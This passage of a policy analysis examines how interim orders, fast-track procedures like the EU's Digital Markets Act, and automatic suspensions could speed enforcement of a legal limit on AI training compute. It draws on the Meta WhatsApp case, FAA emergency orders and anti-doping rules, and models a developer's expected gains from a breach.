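Companies can connect their systems to WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, through an interface, the WhatsApp for Business API. Meta opened it to businesses of all sizes in May 2022, and makers of AI assistants began to use it. OpenAI's ChatGPT joined in December 2024, according to Schrepel (2026), in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*. By OpenAI's count, 50 million people used it there. On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its terms to bar all general-purpose AI assistants except its own, Meta AI.

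The table follows the case from that day, with dates from Schrepel and from PPC Land (2026), a trade publication.

| Date | Step | Months since the change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Meta bars new AI assistants | 0 |
| 4 December 2025 | Commission opens its investigation | 1.6 |
| 15 January 2026 | ban extends to assistants already on WhatsApp | 3.0 |
| 9 February 2026 | Commission sends its objections | 3.8 |
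| 4 March 2026 | Meta replaces the ban with a fee | 4.6 |
| 15 April 2026 | Commission sends further objections | 6.0 |
| 5 May 2026 | oral hearing | 6.6 |
| 9 June 2026 | Commission issues the order | 7.8 |
| 16 June 2026 | deadline for compliance (five working days) | 8.0 |

Meta introduced the fee two days after it had answered the first objections. It charged between €0.049 and €0.132 per message, depending on the recipient's country. The assistants' replies had previously been free. The Commission concluded that rivals could not afford the fee, just as they could not get around the ban, but it had to send a second set of objections to add this finding. A company that changes its conduct halfway through a case can therefore make the authority restate the case.

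The order of 9 June required Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp on the old terms, free of charge. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that Meta had dominated the European market for consumer messaging apps since at least January 2023 and had abused that position by shutting out those rivals. The Commission considered the matter urgent because newcomers could still challenge large companies in the young market for AI assistants, but might not be able to later.

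ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Meta called the order overreach and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free what European businesses pay for. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, replied in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing until January. The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case, or until June 2029 at the latest.

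The Commission's full decision, published on 20 October 2026, rejected Meta's arguments that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified the ban and that the fee restored real access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The legal basis is fairly new. Since 1998, a dominant company's refusal to share its infrastructure has counted as abuse only under strict conditions, one of which is that rivals cannot do without it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice dropped that condition for infrastructure that a company had developed for others to use. Schrepel reviewed 676 Commission decisions and found that only the WhatsApp order cites that ruling. Steptoe nevertheless expects the main case to depend on whether rival assistants need WhatsApp. Because an interim order requires only a finding of infringement at first sight,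 the Commission could act before the courts had settled that question.

Meta appealed to the General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm that advises it. Ferrari and Hirst (2026), in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*, expect the case to test the Commission's rare use of this power. An appeal does not automatically suspend the order, and there appears to be no public report of a request to suspend it. In the Android case, the General Court ruled about 47 months after Google filed its challenge. At that pace, it would rule on Meta's appeal in July 2030, about a year after the order must end.

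Eight months is fast for a competition authority that takes an average of 5.6 years to reach a prohibition decision on dominance, but it is longer than the whole training run in the example breach. Meta also announced its new terms publicly, which gave the Commission an advantage that a regulator of AI training might not have.

### Faster orders and what became of them

Other authorities moved sooner against the same conduct. Italy's competition authority widened an existing investigation to cover Meta's new terms on 25 November 2025 and issued an interim order on 24 December. Brazil's authority issued one on 12 January 2026, but a federal court soon suspended it. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* attributes the speed of national authorities in Europe to lower legal thresholds and simpler procedure. The Commission goes through nearly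 the same steps for an interim order as for a final decision, including access to the file, written submissions and an oral hearing.

Meta responded to the Italian order by letting rival assistants back in for a fee, and it later did the same across Europe. The Commission's order ruled this out by requiring access on the earlier terms, which were free of charge.

Broadcom is the only other company against which the Commission has used Article 8. Its contracts with six major customers required them to buy certain chips exclusively or almost exclusively from Broadcom. The Commission opened the case in June 2019 and in October ordered Broadcom to stop applying the exclusivity clauses. About a year later, Broadcom settled without a fine by promising to suspend such arrangements for seven years. The order may well have encouraged the settlement, because Broadcom could no longer benefit from the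 clauses by prolonging the case.

The fastest of these orders was against an AI developer, OpenAI. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority objected, among other things, that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked users in Italy the day after the order. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

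In December 2024, 21 months after the block, the authority announced a €15 million fine, which a court in Rome later annulled. Losing Italian users for four weeks probably affected a company of OpenAI's size more than the fine did. But the block applied only in Italy, and OpenAI went on using and selling the same models elsewhere.

| Order | Time to the order | Counted from | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
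| Italian data authority, OpenAI | 10 days | data leak | service returned after four weeks |
| Italian competition authority, Meta | 29 days | widening of the investigation | Meta charged rivals for access |
| Commission, Broadcom | 112 days | opening of the case | settlement without a fine |
| Commission, Meta | 187 days | opening of the case | appeal pending |

Before Broadcom, the Commission had last tried an interim order in 2001, under the older rules. It told IMS Health, which sold data on medicine sales, to license its database structure to competitors. According to Steptoe, a court suspended the order within months because the Commission's legal reasoning was open to serious doubt and the harm was not irreparable. The Commission eventually withdrew the order. That case and the WhatsApp case both depended on disputed law about when a dominant company must share what it has built. A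 numerical training limit leaves less law to dispute, so a court would have less reason to suspend an order on those grounds.

### The proposal to lower the European threshold

In July 2025 the Commission asked for views on making Article 8 easier to use. The options include changing the legal test and shortening the procedure, possibly by letting the Commission issue an order without first hearing the company, as Paul, Weiss notes. Kirkwood cites a Commission-funded review in which a Commission case manager and a practising lawyer both called the standard of serious and irreparable harm excessively burdensome.

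Norton Rose Fulbright thought in February 2026 that the Commission was unlikely to lower the legal test much. It found shorter procedures more plausible, such as a purely written one for especially urgent cases. The Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026*. It is unclear whether the Commission kept to that date, and Paul, Weiss expects any changes to take several years to come into force. Meanwhile, the Commission seems ready to use its existing power. A week before the WhatsApp order, Ribera called interim measures "increasingly important", according to Crofts (2026) in *Interim curbs on corporate conduct are 'increasingly important,' EU's Ribera says*.

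The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation, opposes a lower threshold. It argues that early in a case an authority can't yet tell whether a company is competing hard or shutting rivals out, especially in a market that changes quickly. Some orders will therefore stop lawful conduct. Many of these would be hard to undo, because a company that has redesigned a product or opened its systems to rivals can't easily go back. Other companies would then avoid lawful conduct that might attract an order. ICLE concludes that these losses can exceed the harm from acting late against real violations. It cites the IMS Health case, in which the court warned that the market changes from immediate enforcement "would be very difficult, if not impossible, later to reverse".

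Ribera argued that waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Without the WhatsApp order, she said, the market could have tipped towards one company before the investigation ended, as had happened in digital markets before. She also said the order only restored Meta's own earlier practice. This addresses ICLE's worry about redesigned products in this case, but not in every case.

The two sides disagree mainly about the relative cost of two mistakes. Let a be the chance that the breach is real, given the evidence so far. H is the harm that an order prevents if the breach is real, and L is the loss that it causes if the company has done nothing wrong. An order does more good than harm, on average, if a × H > (1 − a) × L, which is the same as

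a > L / (L + H)

If the two mistakes are equally damaging, the authority should act only when a breach is more likely than not. If the harm (H) is nine times the loss (L), a 10% chance is enough. ICLE thinks L is large and easily overlooked, while Ribera thinks the same of H, but neither gives figures. The inequality also holds the company's conduct fixed, so L has to include the lawful projects that other companies give up for fear of an order.

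### An order against a training run

Article 8 protects only competition, and the AI Act has interim powers but sets no training limit. A legislature that adopted a training limit would need to write an interim power to enforce it. If it wanted that power to cover supporting duties, such as declaring runs and keeping logs, it would have to list them in the law. The Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest platforms, also gives the Commission an interim power. The Commission did not use that power against Meta because, according to Steptoe, it applies only to breaches of the duties listed in the Act, and none of them fitted the case.

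Prima facie evidence for an interim order could come from the hardware. Suppose power records show that 10,000 H100 chips ran almost continuously for 60 days. At 40% of peak speed, they would have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer might reply that it used the chips inefficiently, but even at 10% the total would be 5 × 10²⁴, five times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The authority would not need to know the true efficiency to issue an interim order, because no plausible figure brings the total below the limit.

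Power records can't show whether the chips were carrying out a single training run, training several small models or answering customers' questions. To connect the computation to a single run, the authority would need logs, saved copies of the model, data on traffic between the chips or a statement from an employee. If a developer had a duty to keep logs and refused to hand them over, a court might reasonably count the refusal against it at the interim stage. If the estimate came out just above the limit, a milder first order requiring the developer to preserve its records and admit inspectors would make more sense.

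What the order covers depends on the stage of the run. During training, the authority would order a halt. This is easier to reverse than most of the orders that worry ICLE, because developers regularly save the state of a run and can resume from the last saved copy. The halt delays them and leaves chips idle, but they keep the work already done. After training has ended, there is nothing left to halt, so the order has to cover the finished model.

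It would then require the developer to seal the weights. The developer could encrypt them and give the key to a court-appointed expert, along with a digital fingerprint that anyone could later use to check that the files were unchanged. Deletion would be wrong at this stage, because a developer that won its case could not get the model back. Neither sealing nor deletion can rule out a hidden copy.

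Besides public sales, a ban on deployment would have to cover using the model in the developer's own research, lending it to partners and distilling it into a smaller, lawful one. As Meta's fee suggests, a developer barred from selling the model by name could sell a slightly altered version, so the order should cover any model derived from the sealed weights. It should also forbid the developer from restarting the same run at another site or through another company.

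The penalties for disobeying an interim order must exceed the profits from doing so. If Meta ignores the WhatsApp order, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its yearly turnover and add a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. At Anthropic's revenue rate in October 2026, about $81 billion a year, the daily penalty would be at most $11 million, less than the extra $16.4 million a day that the developer in the example breach makes. The maximum may be far lower for a fast-growing company, because the law uses the previous year's turnover. The Commission could also impose the 10% fine, but the developer could contest it for years, which brings back the problem of delay. A daily penalty fixed above the daily profit would be safer, as would an order addressed to the data centre that supplies the computing power.

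### The example breach with a stop at month 8

Suppose an order takes effect at month 8 of the example breach and the developer obeys it. That matches the time from Meta's change of terms to the deadline for compliance. By then the developer has been selling the model for two months. In billions of dollars, those profits are worth

40 × (e^(−0.15 × 6/12) − e^(−0.15 × 8/12)) = 40 × (0.9277 − 0.9048) = 0.92

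The order may fail, just as the fine may. If it has the same 0.8 chance of being imposed and upheld, the expected gain is

0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 9.62 = 2.7

Without an order, the developer gains $9.6 billion from the breach before any fine. A fine of $20 billion after five years has an expected cost of $7.6 billion today. The developer therefore makes about $2.1 billion from the breach if it faces only the fine, but loses about $4.9 billion if it also faces the order.

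The next table compares orders that take effect in different months. The last column gives the longest delay of the fine at which the developer still obeys the limit.

| Order takes effect | Expected gain today ($bn) | Result with a fine after five years ($bn) | Lag after which the breach pays (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| by month 6 | 1.9 | −5.6 | 14.1 |
| month 8 | 2.7 | −4.9 | 12.0 |
| month 12 | 4.1 | −3.5 | 9.1 |
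| month 18 | 6.1 | −1.5 | 6.5 |
| month 24 | 7.9 | +0.3 | 4.7 |
| no order | 9.6 | +2.1 | 3.4 |

If an interim measure stops the conduct at month 8, the authority has 12 years to collect the fine instead of 3.4. That is enough time for most cases, but not for one as long as Google Android.

The interim order can't replace the fine. Without a fine, the developer can still expect to earn $2.7 billion from the breach before training costs. Training on 100,000 chips for six months costs about $0.9 billion at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, so the developer would still expect a profit. Even if it were certain to be stopped at month 8, it would roughly break even and keep the research knowledge.

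These results assume that the authority finds the run early. Suppose it learns of the breach only when the model goes on sale, at month 6, and then takes as long to act as the Commission did after Meta's announcement. The order then takes effect at month 14, and the expected gain rises to $4.7 billion. A fine after five years still deters the developer, but by a margin of $2.8 billion instead of $4.9 billion. If the authority moved as fast as the Italian competition authority, the order would arrive about a month after the investigation began.

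An interim order can deter a breach even if it is unlikely to be issued, provided it stays in force. If the fine comes after five years, a 24% chance of an order stopping sales at month 8 is enough to make the breach unprofitable. But if a court suspends the order after three months, roughly as happened with IMS Health, the developer resumes sales at month 11 and keeps 86% of its original gain.

An interim order also gives a developer that expects to be cleared a reason to want a quick decision, so that it can sell its model before rivals catch up. A guilty developer may still prefer delay because the fine loses value over time, unless it can settle early in exchange for permission to use part of what it has built.

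### Who bears the loss from a mistaken order

Suppose the run was within the limit and the authority needs six months to find this out. If the developer would have made the same $6 billion a year from the lawful model, the halt costs it $3 billion, because rivals still catch up at month 30. If the halt comes during training, 100,000 idle chips cost it about another $150 million a month at the price assumed above.

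Under present rules, the developer would bear most of the losses from a wrongly imposed interim measure. American courts usually require the party seeking an injunction to post security, from which the other side can recover its losses if the injunction was wrong, but the federal government is exempt. In the EU, a company can sue for damages after an unlawful decision, but it has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law, and an honest misjudgement on incomplete evidence will seldom qualify.

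A legislature could instead promise compensation to any developer that the final decision clears. If one order in ten were mistaken, at $3 billion each, this would cost the state an average of $300 million per order. Compensation would address much of ICLE's objection without raising the standard of proof. The money should come from the general budget, because an authority that had to pay from its own might hesitate to issue an order even when the evidence was strong. If orders also lapsed after two months unless a court renewed them, a mistake that the court caught then would cost the developer $1 billion in lost profit instead of $3 billion.

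Mistaken orders also weaken deterrence slightly, because they make obeying the limit less rewarding. A developer that obeys but thinks it has a 5% chance of being wrongly stopped for six months has an expected loss of $150 million. In the example, obeying the limit is worth $4.9 billion more than breaking it, so this loss reduces the advantage by only 3%.

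## Fast-track procedures that shorten the case

An interim order can stop a developer's profits early, but the fine still comes late. A fast-track procedure brings forward both the fine and the final order to stop. The best test of such procedures is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, which gives the largest digital platforms a list of duties. The European Commission can fine them for breaching these duties without proving dominance and abuse, which it had to prove in the Google Android case.

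### Listed duties instead of proof of harm

The DMA applies to companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is large enough and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU in each of the last three years. A company that meets these thresholds must notify the Commission, but can argue that it is not a gatekeeper. After designation, the Commission only has to show that the company broke one of the listed duties.

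A fast-track procedure shortens the investigation and the hearing. In the first cases under the EU's Digital Markets Act, it also helped with detection, because the gatekeepers (the large platforms the Act covers) had to report how they were complying. Their duties took effect on 7 March 2024, and the European Commission opened its first investigations on 25 March. In the Google Android antitrust case, 27 months passed between the start of the conduct and the first complaint.

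Two of the first cases ended on 23 April 2025. Apple had restricted app developers from telling customers about offers outside its App Store, and Meta had not offered people a version of its services that used less of their personal data (Munch, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*, 2025). Two decisions against Google followed on 23 July 2026. Google had favoured its own services in search results and had restricted app developers in much the same way as Apple (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

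| Case | Months from opening to preliminary findings | Months from opening to decision | Fine (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, app store | 3 | 13 | 500 |
| Meta, personal data | 3 | 13 | 200 |
| Google, search results | 12 | 28 | 460 |
| Google, app store | 12 | 28 | 430 |

Counted from the formal opening, the Commission took 39 months to reach its Android decision. The Google cases under the DMA were 11 months shorter, and the Apple and Meta cases were 26 months shorter. Houthoff's *Google fined* (2026), a law firm's note, puts the time saved at more than half, comparing five years for Android with just over two for the DMA decisions, but it counts Android from the complaint and the DMA cases from the formal opening.

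The older case over Google's shopping service is a closer match for the search decision, since it also concerned Google favouring its own service. The Commission decided it 79 months after formally opening it, though failed settlement talks took more than two years of that.

Listed duties can also prohibit conduct that does more good than harm. Google argues that compliance will force it to remove live prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants from European search results, according to PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal, says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026). In a dominance case, Google could have used the benefits of showing this information to justify its conduct.

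The numerical thresholds have a similar weakness. By April 2026, companies had filed 15 rebuttals against designation, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), a review of the DMA. The Commission accepted seven outright, agreeing that the services should not be covered even though they met the thresholds. It rejected three and investigated the other five further.

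### Deadlines and limits on submissions

Under Article 29 of the DMA, the Commission "shall endeavour" to decide within 12 months of opening a case. It missed that target by one month with Apple and Meta and by 16 months with Google. Some respondents to the Commission's review asked for binding deadlines.

The DMA has a firmer six-month deadline for specification decisions, which set out in detail how a gatekeeper must comply with a duty. The Commission opened two such proceedings against Apple on 19 September 2024 and finished both on 19 March 2025. These were easier to finish on time because specification proceedings do not require the Commission to establish a breach and carry no fine. Even so, some respondents complained of too many information requests with too little time to answer, and some gatekeepers raised concerns about their rights of defence.

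A binding deadline also needs a consequence for missing it. If the case lapses, as under the Italian rule on criminal trials, the developer has a reason to stall. If the authority wins by default, the developer loses because the authority was slow. A legislature could instead let a court order the authority to decide by a set date.

Limits on submissions shorten the hearing. The DMA's procedural rules cap the length of companies' written replies, which saves reading time but may leave too little room for a technical defence. Restricting access to the file saves more time. Hogan Lovells' *A new pitch for EU Antitrust* summarises responses to the planned reform of the EU's general antitrust procedure. Respondents reported that removing business secrets from the documents in a large case takes thousands of hours and costs hundreds of thousands of euros.

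The Commission proposed two ways to reduce this work. Under the first, the accused company sees only the documents cited in the charges, while its outside lawyers and experts see the whole file in confidence. Under the second, only the outside advisers see any documents. Of 23 respondents who assessed the options, 14 preferred the first, because outside advisers can't always judge what a document means. In a training case, the developer's own engineers might be the only people who can explain a log.

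### Negotiated outcomes

Negotiation can remove the need for a decision and an appeal. In March 2024 the Commission also began investigating how easily iPhone users could choose a different browser and uninstall Apple's apps. Apple made both easier, and the Commission closed the case without a fine on 23 April 2025, the day it fined Apple in the other case. The negotiated case took just as long, but left Apple no fine to challenge in court.

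The Google cases took longer. Sixteen months passed between the preliminary findings and the decisions, and during that time Google proposed and tested changes to its search results.

If the authority accepts commitments without a fine, the developer keeps whatever it has already earned. In the example breach, a promise to withdraw the model at month 24 would leave the developer with $7.5 billion of the original $9.6 billion gain.

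A settlement in which the developer pays can avoid this, but the amount it will agree to pay depends on how long the case would otherwise take. Suppose the authority offers to settle in year 2, and the developer expects to pay its $20 billion fine in year 5 if it refuses. At the example's odds and discount rate, refusing is equivalent to paying $10.2 billion in year 2. The developer will therefore reject a 10% discount, the standard reduction for settling an EU cartel case, and hold out for about 49%. Settling saves the authority work but doesn't restore the deterrence lost to delay, because the developer won't pay more than it expects to lose by refusing.

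### Faster appeals and decisions that bind in the meantime

The courts have remained slow. Meta, Apple and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, all challenged their designations as gatekeepers in November 2023. The General Court heard ByteDance's case under its expedited procedure, which normally allows only one round of written arguments, and dismissed it after eight months. Meta's case, *Meta Platforms Inc v European Commission* (2026), took 31 months, including a year between the hearing and the General Court's ruling. Apple's took about 32 months and ended in July 2026, when the court dismissed all the company's claims, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU court dismisses Apple core-service challenge* (2026).

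An expedited procedure gives the company less opportunity to develop its arguments and the court less time to test complex evidence. It also shortens proceedings only in the court that uses it. ByteDance's appeal to the Court of Justice was still pending in April 2026, 21 months after the General Court's ruling.

Meta and Apple challenged their fines in July 2025. Apple argues that the Commission misread the law, infringed its rights of defence and had no legal basis for a fine, according to MLex's *Apple challenges DMA non-compliance fine at EU court* (2025). If the court takes as long as it did over Meta's designation, it will rule in early 2028. If a further appeal then takes as long as Google's in the Android case, the fines will become final in late 2031, more than seven years after the duties took effect. That would be about half the enforcement lag of the Android case, but most of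 it would be spent in court.

Google said in July 2026 that it was considering an appeal against its fines. No filing appears to have been publicly reported, but the EU published its official notices of the Apple and Meta challenges three months after they were filed, so a recent challenge by Google could still be unpublished. Google has appealed against separate orders that require it to share search data and open Android to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

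Slow appeals matter less when the company must comply with the decision in the meantime. China Daily reports that Apple changed its App Store terms in June 2025, two months after the decision and before it went to court, to avoid daily penalties of €50 million. Ten days of those penalties would have equalled the fine. Apple has also begun to carry out the specification decisions while challenging them, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

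The burden falls on companies that later win in court. In June 2026 the General Court annulled Meta's designation for Marketplace, its service for classified ads, but upheld the one for Messenger (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The Commission had already withdrawn the Marketplace designation in April 2025, but by then Meta had spent 13 months complying with the duties it imposed. Other losses would be harder to reverse, since Google can't take back search data once rivals have used it.

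### The example breach after two years

Suppose the authority decides the example breach at month 24, the order to stop takes effect at once, and the developer pays the fine immediately. Both the order and the fine have a 0.8 chance of standing. The developer's expected gain is

0.8 × 7.48 + 0.2 × 9.62 = 7.9

in billions of dollars. The expected penalty is 16 × e^(−0.15 × 2), or $11.9 billion. The breach no longer pays, but the developer keeps 82% of the original gain, along with its research knowledge.

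The next table shows how this result depends on the date of the decision and on the appeals.

| Course of the case | Expected gain ($bn) | Expected penalty today ($bn) | Result for the developer ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and payment at month 13, as fast as the Apple and Meta decisions | 4.4 | 13.6 | −9.2 |
| Decision and payment at month 24 | 7.9 | 11.9 | −3.9 |
| Decision and payment at month 28, as fast as the Google decisions | 9.1 | 11.3 | −2.2 |
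| Decision at month 24, payment after an 8-month appeal | 7.9 | 10.7 | −2.8 |
| Decision at month 24, payment after a 31-month appeal | 7.9 | 8.0 | −0.1 |
| The same, but the order to stop also waits for the appeal | 9.6 | 8.0 | +1.6 |
| Decision at month 24, payment after appeals of 31 and 46 months | 7.9 | 4.5 | +3.4 |

A decision reached in two years deters the developer only if collecting the fine doesn't have to wait for two ordinary appeals. A legislature could let the authority request an expedited appeal, because a developer that pays only after the appeals end has no reason to ask for one. Requiring the developer to pay when the decision is issued, with a refund if it wins on appeal, would have a larger effect.

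The table counts from the start of the breach, but the DMA durations count from the opening of the case. If the authority discovers the run only when the model goes on sale at month 6, a case as slow as Google's ends at month 34, after the extra profits have stopped. The fine would still exceed the gain, but only by about $0.8 billion.

### A numerical limit and a duty to declare

A training limit suits fast-track procedures because a FLOP threshold is a bright-line rule, so whether a developer has broken it depends on a fact rather than a judgement about harm. A developer that exceeded the limit would have broken the law even if its model turned out to be harmless.

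Companies can still dispute what counts toward a numerical threshold. To count a platform's users, the Commission must first decide where one service ends and another begins, and Apple disputed its treatment of the App Store as a single service. A law limiting AI training could avoid similar disputes over separate stages of training by counting all the computation that contributed to a model, including the training of any earlier model it was built from.

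It could also presume that all the computing at a site belonged to one run unless the developer's records showed otherwise. The DMA puts a similar burden on companies that dispute their gatekeeper status, and the General Court upheld this approach in ByteDance's case. An honest developer with poor records could lose under this presumption, so the authority should accept other evidence, such as an independent examination of the models trained at the site.

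Runs near the limit remain difficult to measure. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and the authority estimates that a run used between 0.7 and 1.5 × 10²⁴, it can't prove a breach. But suppose the law also requires developers to declare every run above 10²³ FLOP before it starts, with its location, chips and planned size. Even the lowest estimate is seven times the declaration threshold, so the authority has to prove only that the run took place and that the register contains no declaration for it.

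The authority could compare the register with each site's power and chip records, and give the developer a few weeks to explain any computing that no declaration covers. This would shorten the investigation, because the authority would not have to establish the run's exact size. The international agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues could accommodate such a rule, since it already requires approval for runs well below the size it bans.

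The penalty for a missing declaration has to be large. Under the DMA, a company that fails to notify the Commission of passing the thresholds risks a fine of up to 1% of its turnover, compared with 10% for breaking a listed duty. With the same ratio, the developer in the example would risk $2 billion for staying silent, far less than it gains. But a $20 billion fine for a clerical error would be absurd. The law could let developers declare late for a modest fee until the authority first asks about the run, and apply the full penalty after that.

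Easier proof also makes the penalty more certain. If a declaration duty raised the chance that the order and fine are upheld from 0.8 to 0.95, the developer's expected loss in the two-year case would grow from $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion. Deciding the case six months sooner would increase the expected loss by only slightly more than that.

A duty to declare training runs helps less against a developer that declares a run just below the limit and then exceeds it. The authority would still have to measure the run, though it would know where to look and could require logs from the start.

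### When the developer changes its conduct

A quick decision may still fail if the company changes its conduct just enough that the authority must start again. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models this as a repeated game. A regulator chooses how well it can detect violations, and a firm decides whether to break the rule. If the regulator catches and punishes the firm, the firm can pay to redesign its conduct into a modified violation, which the regulator must detect again.

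When the law caps sanctions, the game has three possible stable outcomes: the firm obeys from the start, breaks the rule until the regulator recognises the violation, or keeps redesigning after every sanction. Better monitoring can move the firm from constant redesign to stopping once caught, but only if the regulator invests enough. If it invests too little, it may catch more violations and do more work without reducing the total harm. If AI makes redesign cheaper for the firm, the regulator has to invest even more.

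A developer might respond to a sanction by moving its training to a rented site abroad, or by training several smaller models and combining them. A simple calculation, separate from the model by Jin and colleagues, shows how much time the authority then has. Suppose that redesign is free, every version earns $6 billion a year until the authority stops it, and every case ends in a $20 billion fine. If detection and the case together take T years, redesign pays when

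(6 / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15T)) > 20 × e^(−0.15T)

Redesign is worthwhile when T is more than 2.7 years. To prevent that, an authority that needs 18 months to detect the modified breach has about 14 months to finish the case. If detection alone takes longer than 2.7 years, a faster procedure can't deter redesign, even if the authority decides the case on the day it finds the breach.

The DMA cases show how a decision can lead to another round of review. Apple's new App Store terms date from June 2025, and the Commission was still assessing Apple's changes when it published its annual report in May 2026. Meta introduced a new advertising choice in January 2026, nine months after its fine, and the Commission planned to gather evidence on that too. Neither change is necessarily a new breach. To limit this repetition, the Commission forbade Apple from replacing the old restrictions with anything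 that has an equivalent object or effect. An order against an AI developer could include a similar ban, with daily penalties that resume without a new case.

Jin and colleagues also find that monitoring can overload the officials who review its alerts, so false alarms matter as much as the detection rate. Suppose developers carry out 1,000 runs a year and ten break the limit. A monitor that catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 5% of the lawful runs produces about 59 alerts, of which only nine are real. Reducing the false alarm rate to 1% leaves about 19 alerts, including the same nine breaches. If the authority instead speeds up cases by moving staff away from reviewing alerts, it may take longer to find the next breach.

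## Automatic suspension when a limit is broken

The fastest decisions under the Digital Markets Act took 13 months, but the model in the example breach goes on sale after six. Under automatic suspension, the developer loses its permission to train, or its access to chips, as soon as a defined trigger occurs, and the review, which usually comes first, takes place afterwards. A legislature can arrange this in three ways: an official issues an order with immediate effect, the law makes the suspension follow from a specified event without an official's decision, or the chips themselves block further training.

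### Orders with immediate effect

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American pilots and airlines and can withdraw their certificates. Holders can appeal to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB's *How to file an Appeal* explains that a timely appeal postpones the FAA's order in routine cases. But under the U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2020), the order takes effect immediately if the FAA tells the NTSB that there is an emergency and that safety requires it. In that case, the FAA doesn't have to hear from the holder before issuing the order.

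An official issues the order after an investigation, and because this relies on the official's judgement, the law provides a quick review. According to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, the holder must surrender the certificate and has two days to dispute the emergency and ten days to appeal against the order. A judge rules on the emergency within five days, without a hearing. If the judge finds no emergency, the holder gets the certificate back while the appeal continues. The Board must decide the whole appeal within 60 days, though the holder can waive the deadlines to gain time for a defence. In July 2026 the NTSB's *Standing Order 26-1* (2026) gave emergency cases priority over all others.

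Routine cases can take far longer. In October 2019, the pilot Glen Hardwick twice flew a plane whose tail number didn't match its papers. The FAA ordered a 150-day suspension in April 2020, but the statute kept the order on hold during the appeal, which the Board didn't decide until February 2025. A federal court upheld the suspension in March 2026 in *Hardwick v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Higginbotham, 2026).

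An order that takes effect immediately saves time only after the authority has found the breach. In February 2026 the FAA immediately revoked the certificate of StarFlite Aviation, a Texas charter company (FAA, 2026). It alleged that managers had falsified pilots' training records from November 2019 to November 2024, so the order came 15 months after the last alleged false entry and more than six years after the first.

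Some emergency orders turn out to be wrong. In 2007 a judge overturned one against the owner of a New York charter firm in less than five weeks, which AIN's *NTSB overturns FAA certificate revocation* (2007) called unusual. Air Trek, a Florida air ambulance company, waited much longer. The FAA suspended its certificate in May 2008 and switched to revocation in June. A judge reversed the revocation in October (Trautvetter, 2008, *NTSB Judge Reinstates Air Trek’s Certificate*). The judge had found only two violations, both at a base the company had closed more than a year before the revocation, and management had not caused them. The FAA appealed and lost in April 2009. Air Trek had been grounded for the whole eleven months, according to AviationPros' *NTSB Finds FAA's Revocation of Air Ambulance Operating Certificate "Short on Proof"* (2009).

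The United States uses similar orders to enforce its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, can issue a temporary denial order without hearing from the company if the bureau shows that a violation is imminent. The order cuts the company off from American goods and technology for up to 180 days, and the bureau can renew it. If the company appeals, a judge has ten working days to recommend a decision and a senior official has five more to make it.

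The bureau can also hold a denial order in reserve. In 2017 it settled with ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea, and suspended a seven-year denial order on condition that ZTE complied with the settlement. In April 2018 it found that ZTE had made false statements about disciplining the staff involved, and immediately activated the order. Within a month ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. In June it agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, and the bureau lifted the order in July, 89 days after activating it. An authority could write a suspended order like this into any settlement with an AI developer, so that a second breach would not require another long case.

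### Consequences that follow without a decision

Under the World Anti-Doping Code, officials must provisionally suspend an athlete when an accredited laboratory reports a positive test for certain substances, such as anabolic steroids. Before notifying the athlete, they check only whether the athlete had a medical exemption and whether the laboratory or the sample collectors made an obvious error. The athlete can then ask for a quick hearing and for a test of a second sample taken at the same time. If the second sample doesn't confirm the first, the suspension ends.

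The Code sets no fixed number of days for the quick hearing, and suspensions vary in length. The tennis player Jannik Sinner had a suspension lifted after one day in April 2024, because he could already explain how a banned steroid had reached his skin. Simona Halep, another player, began a suspension in October 2022 and stayed out for 17 months. In March 2024 the Court of Arbitration for Sport reduced her ban to nine months, which had run out the previous July. Time under suspension counts towards the final ban, but Halep had already served eight months more than hers and could not get them back.

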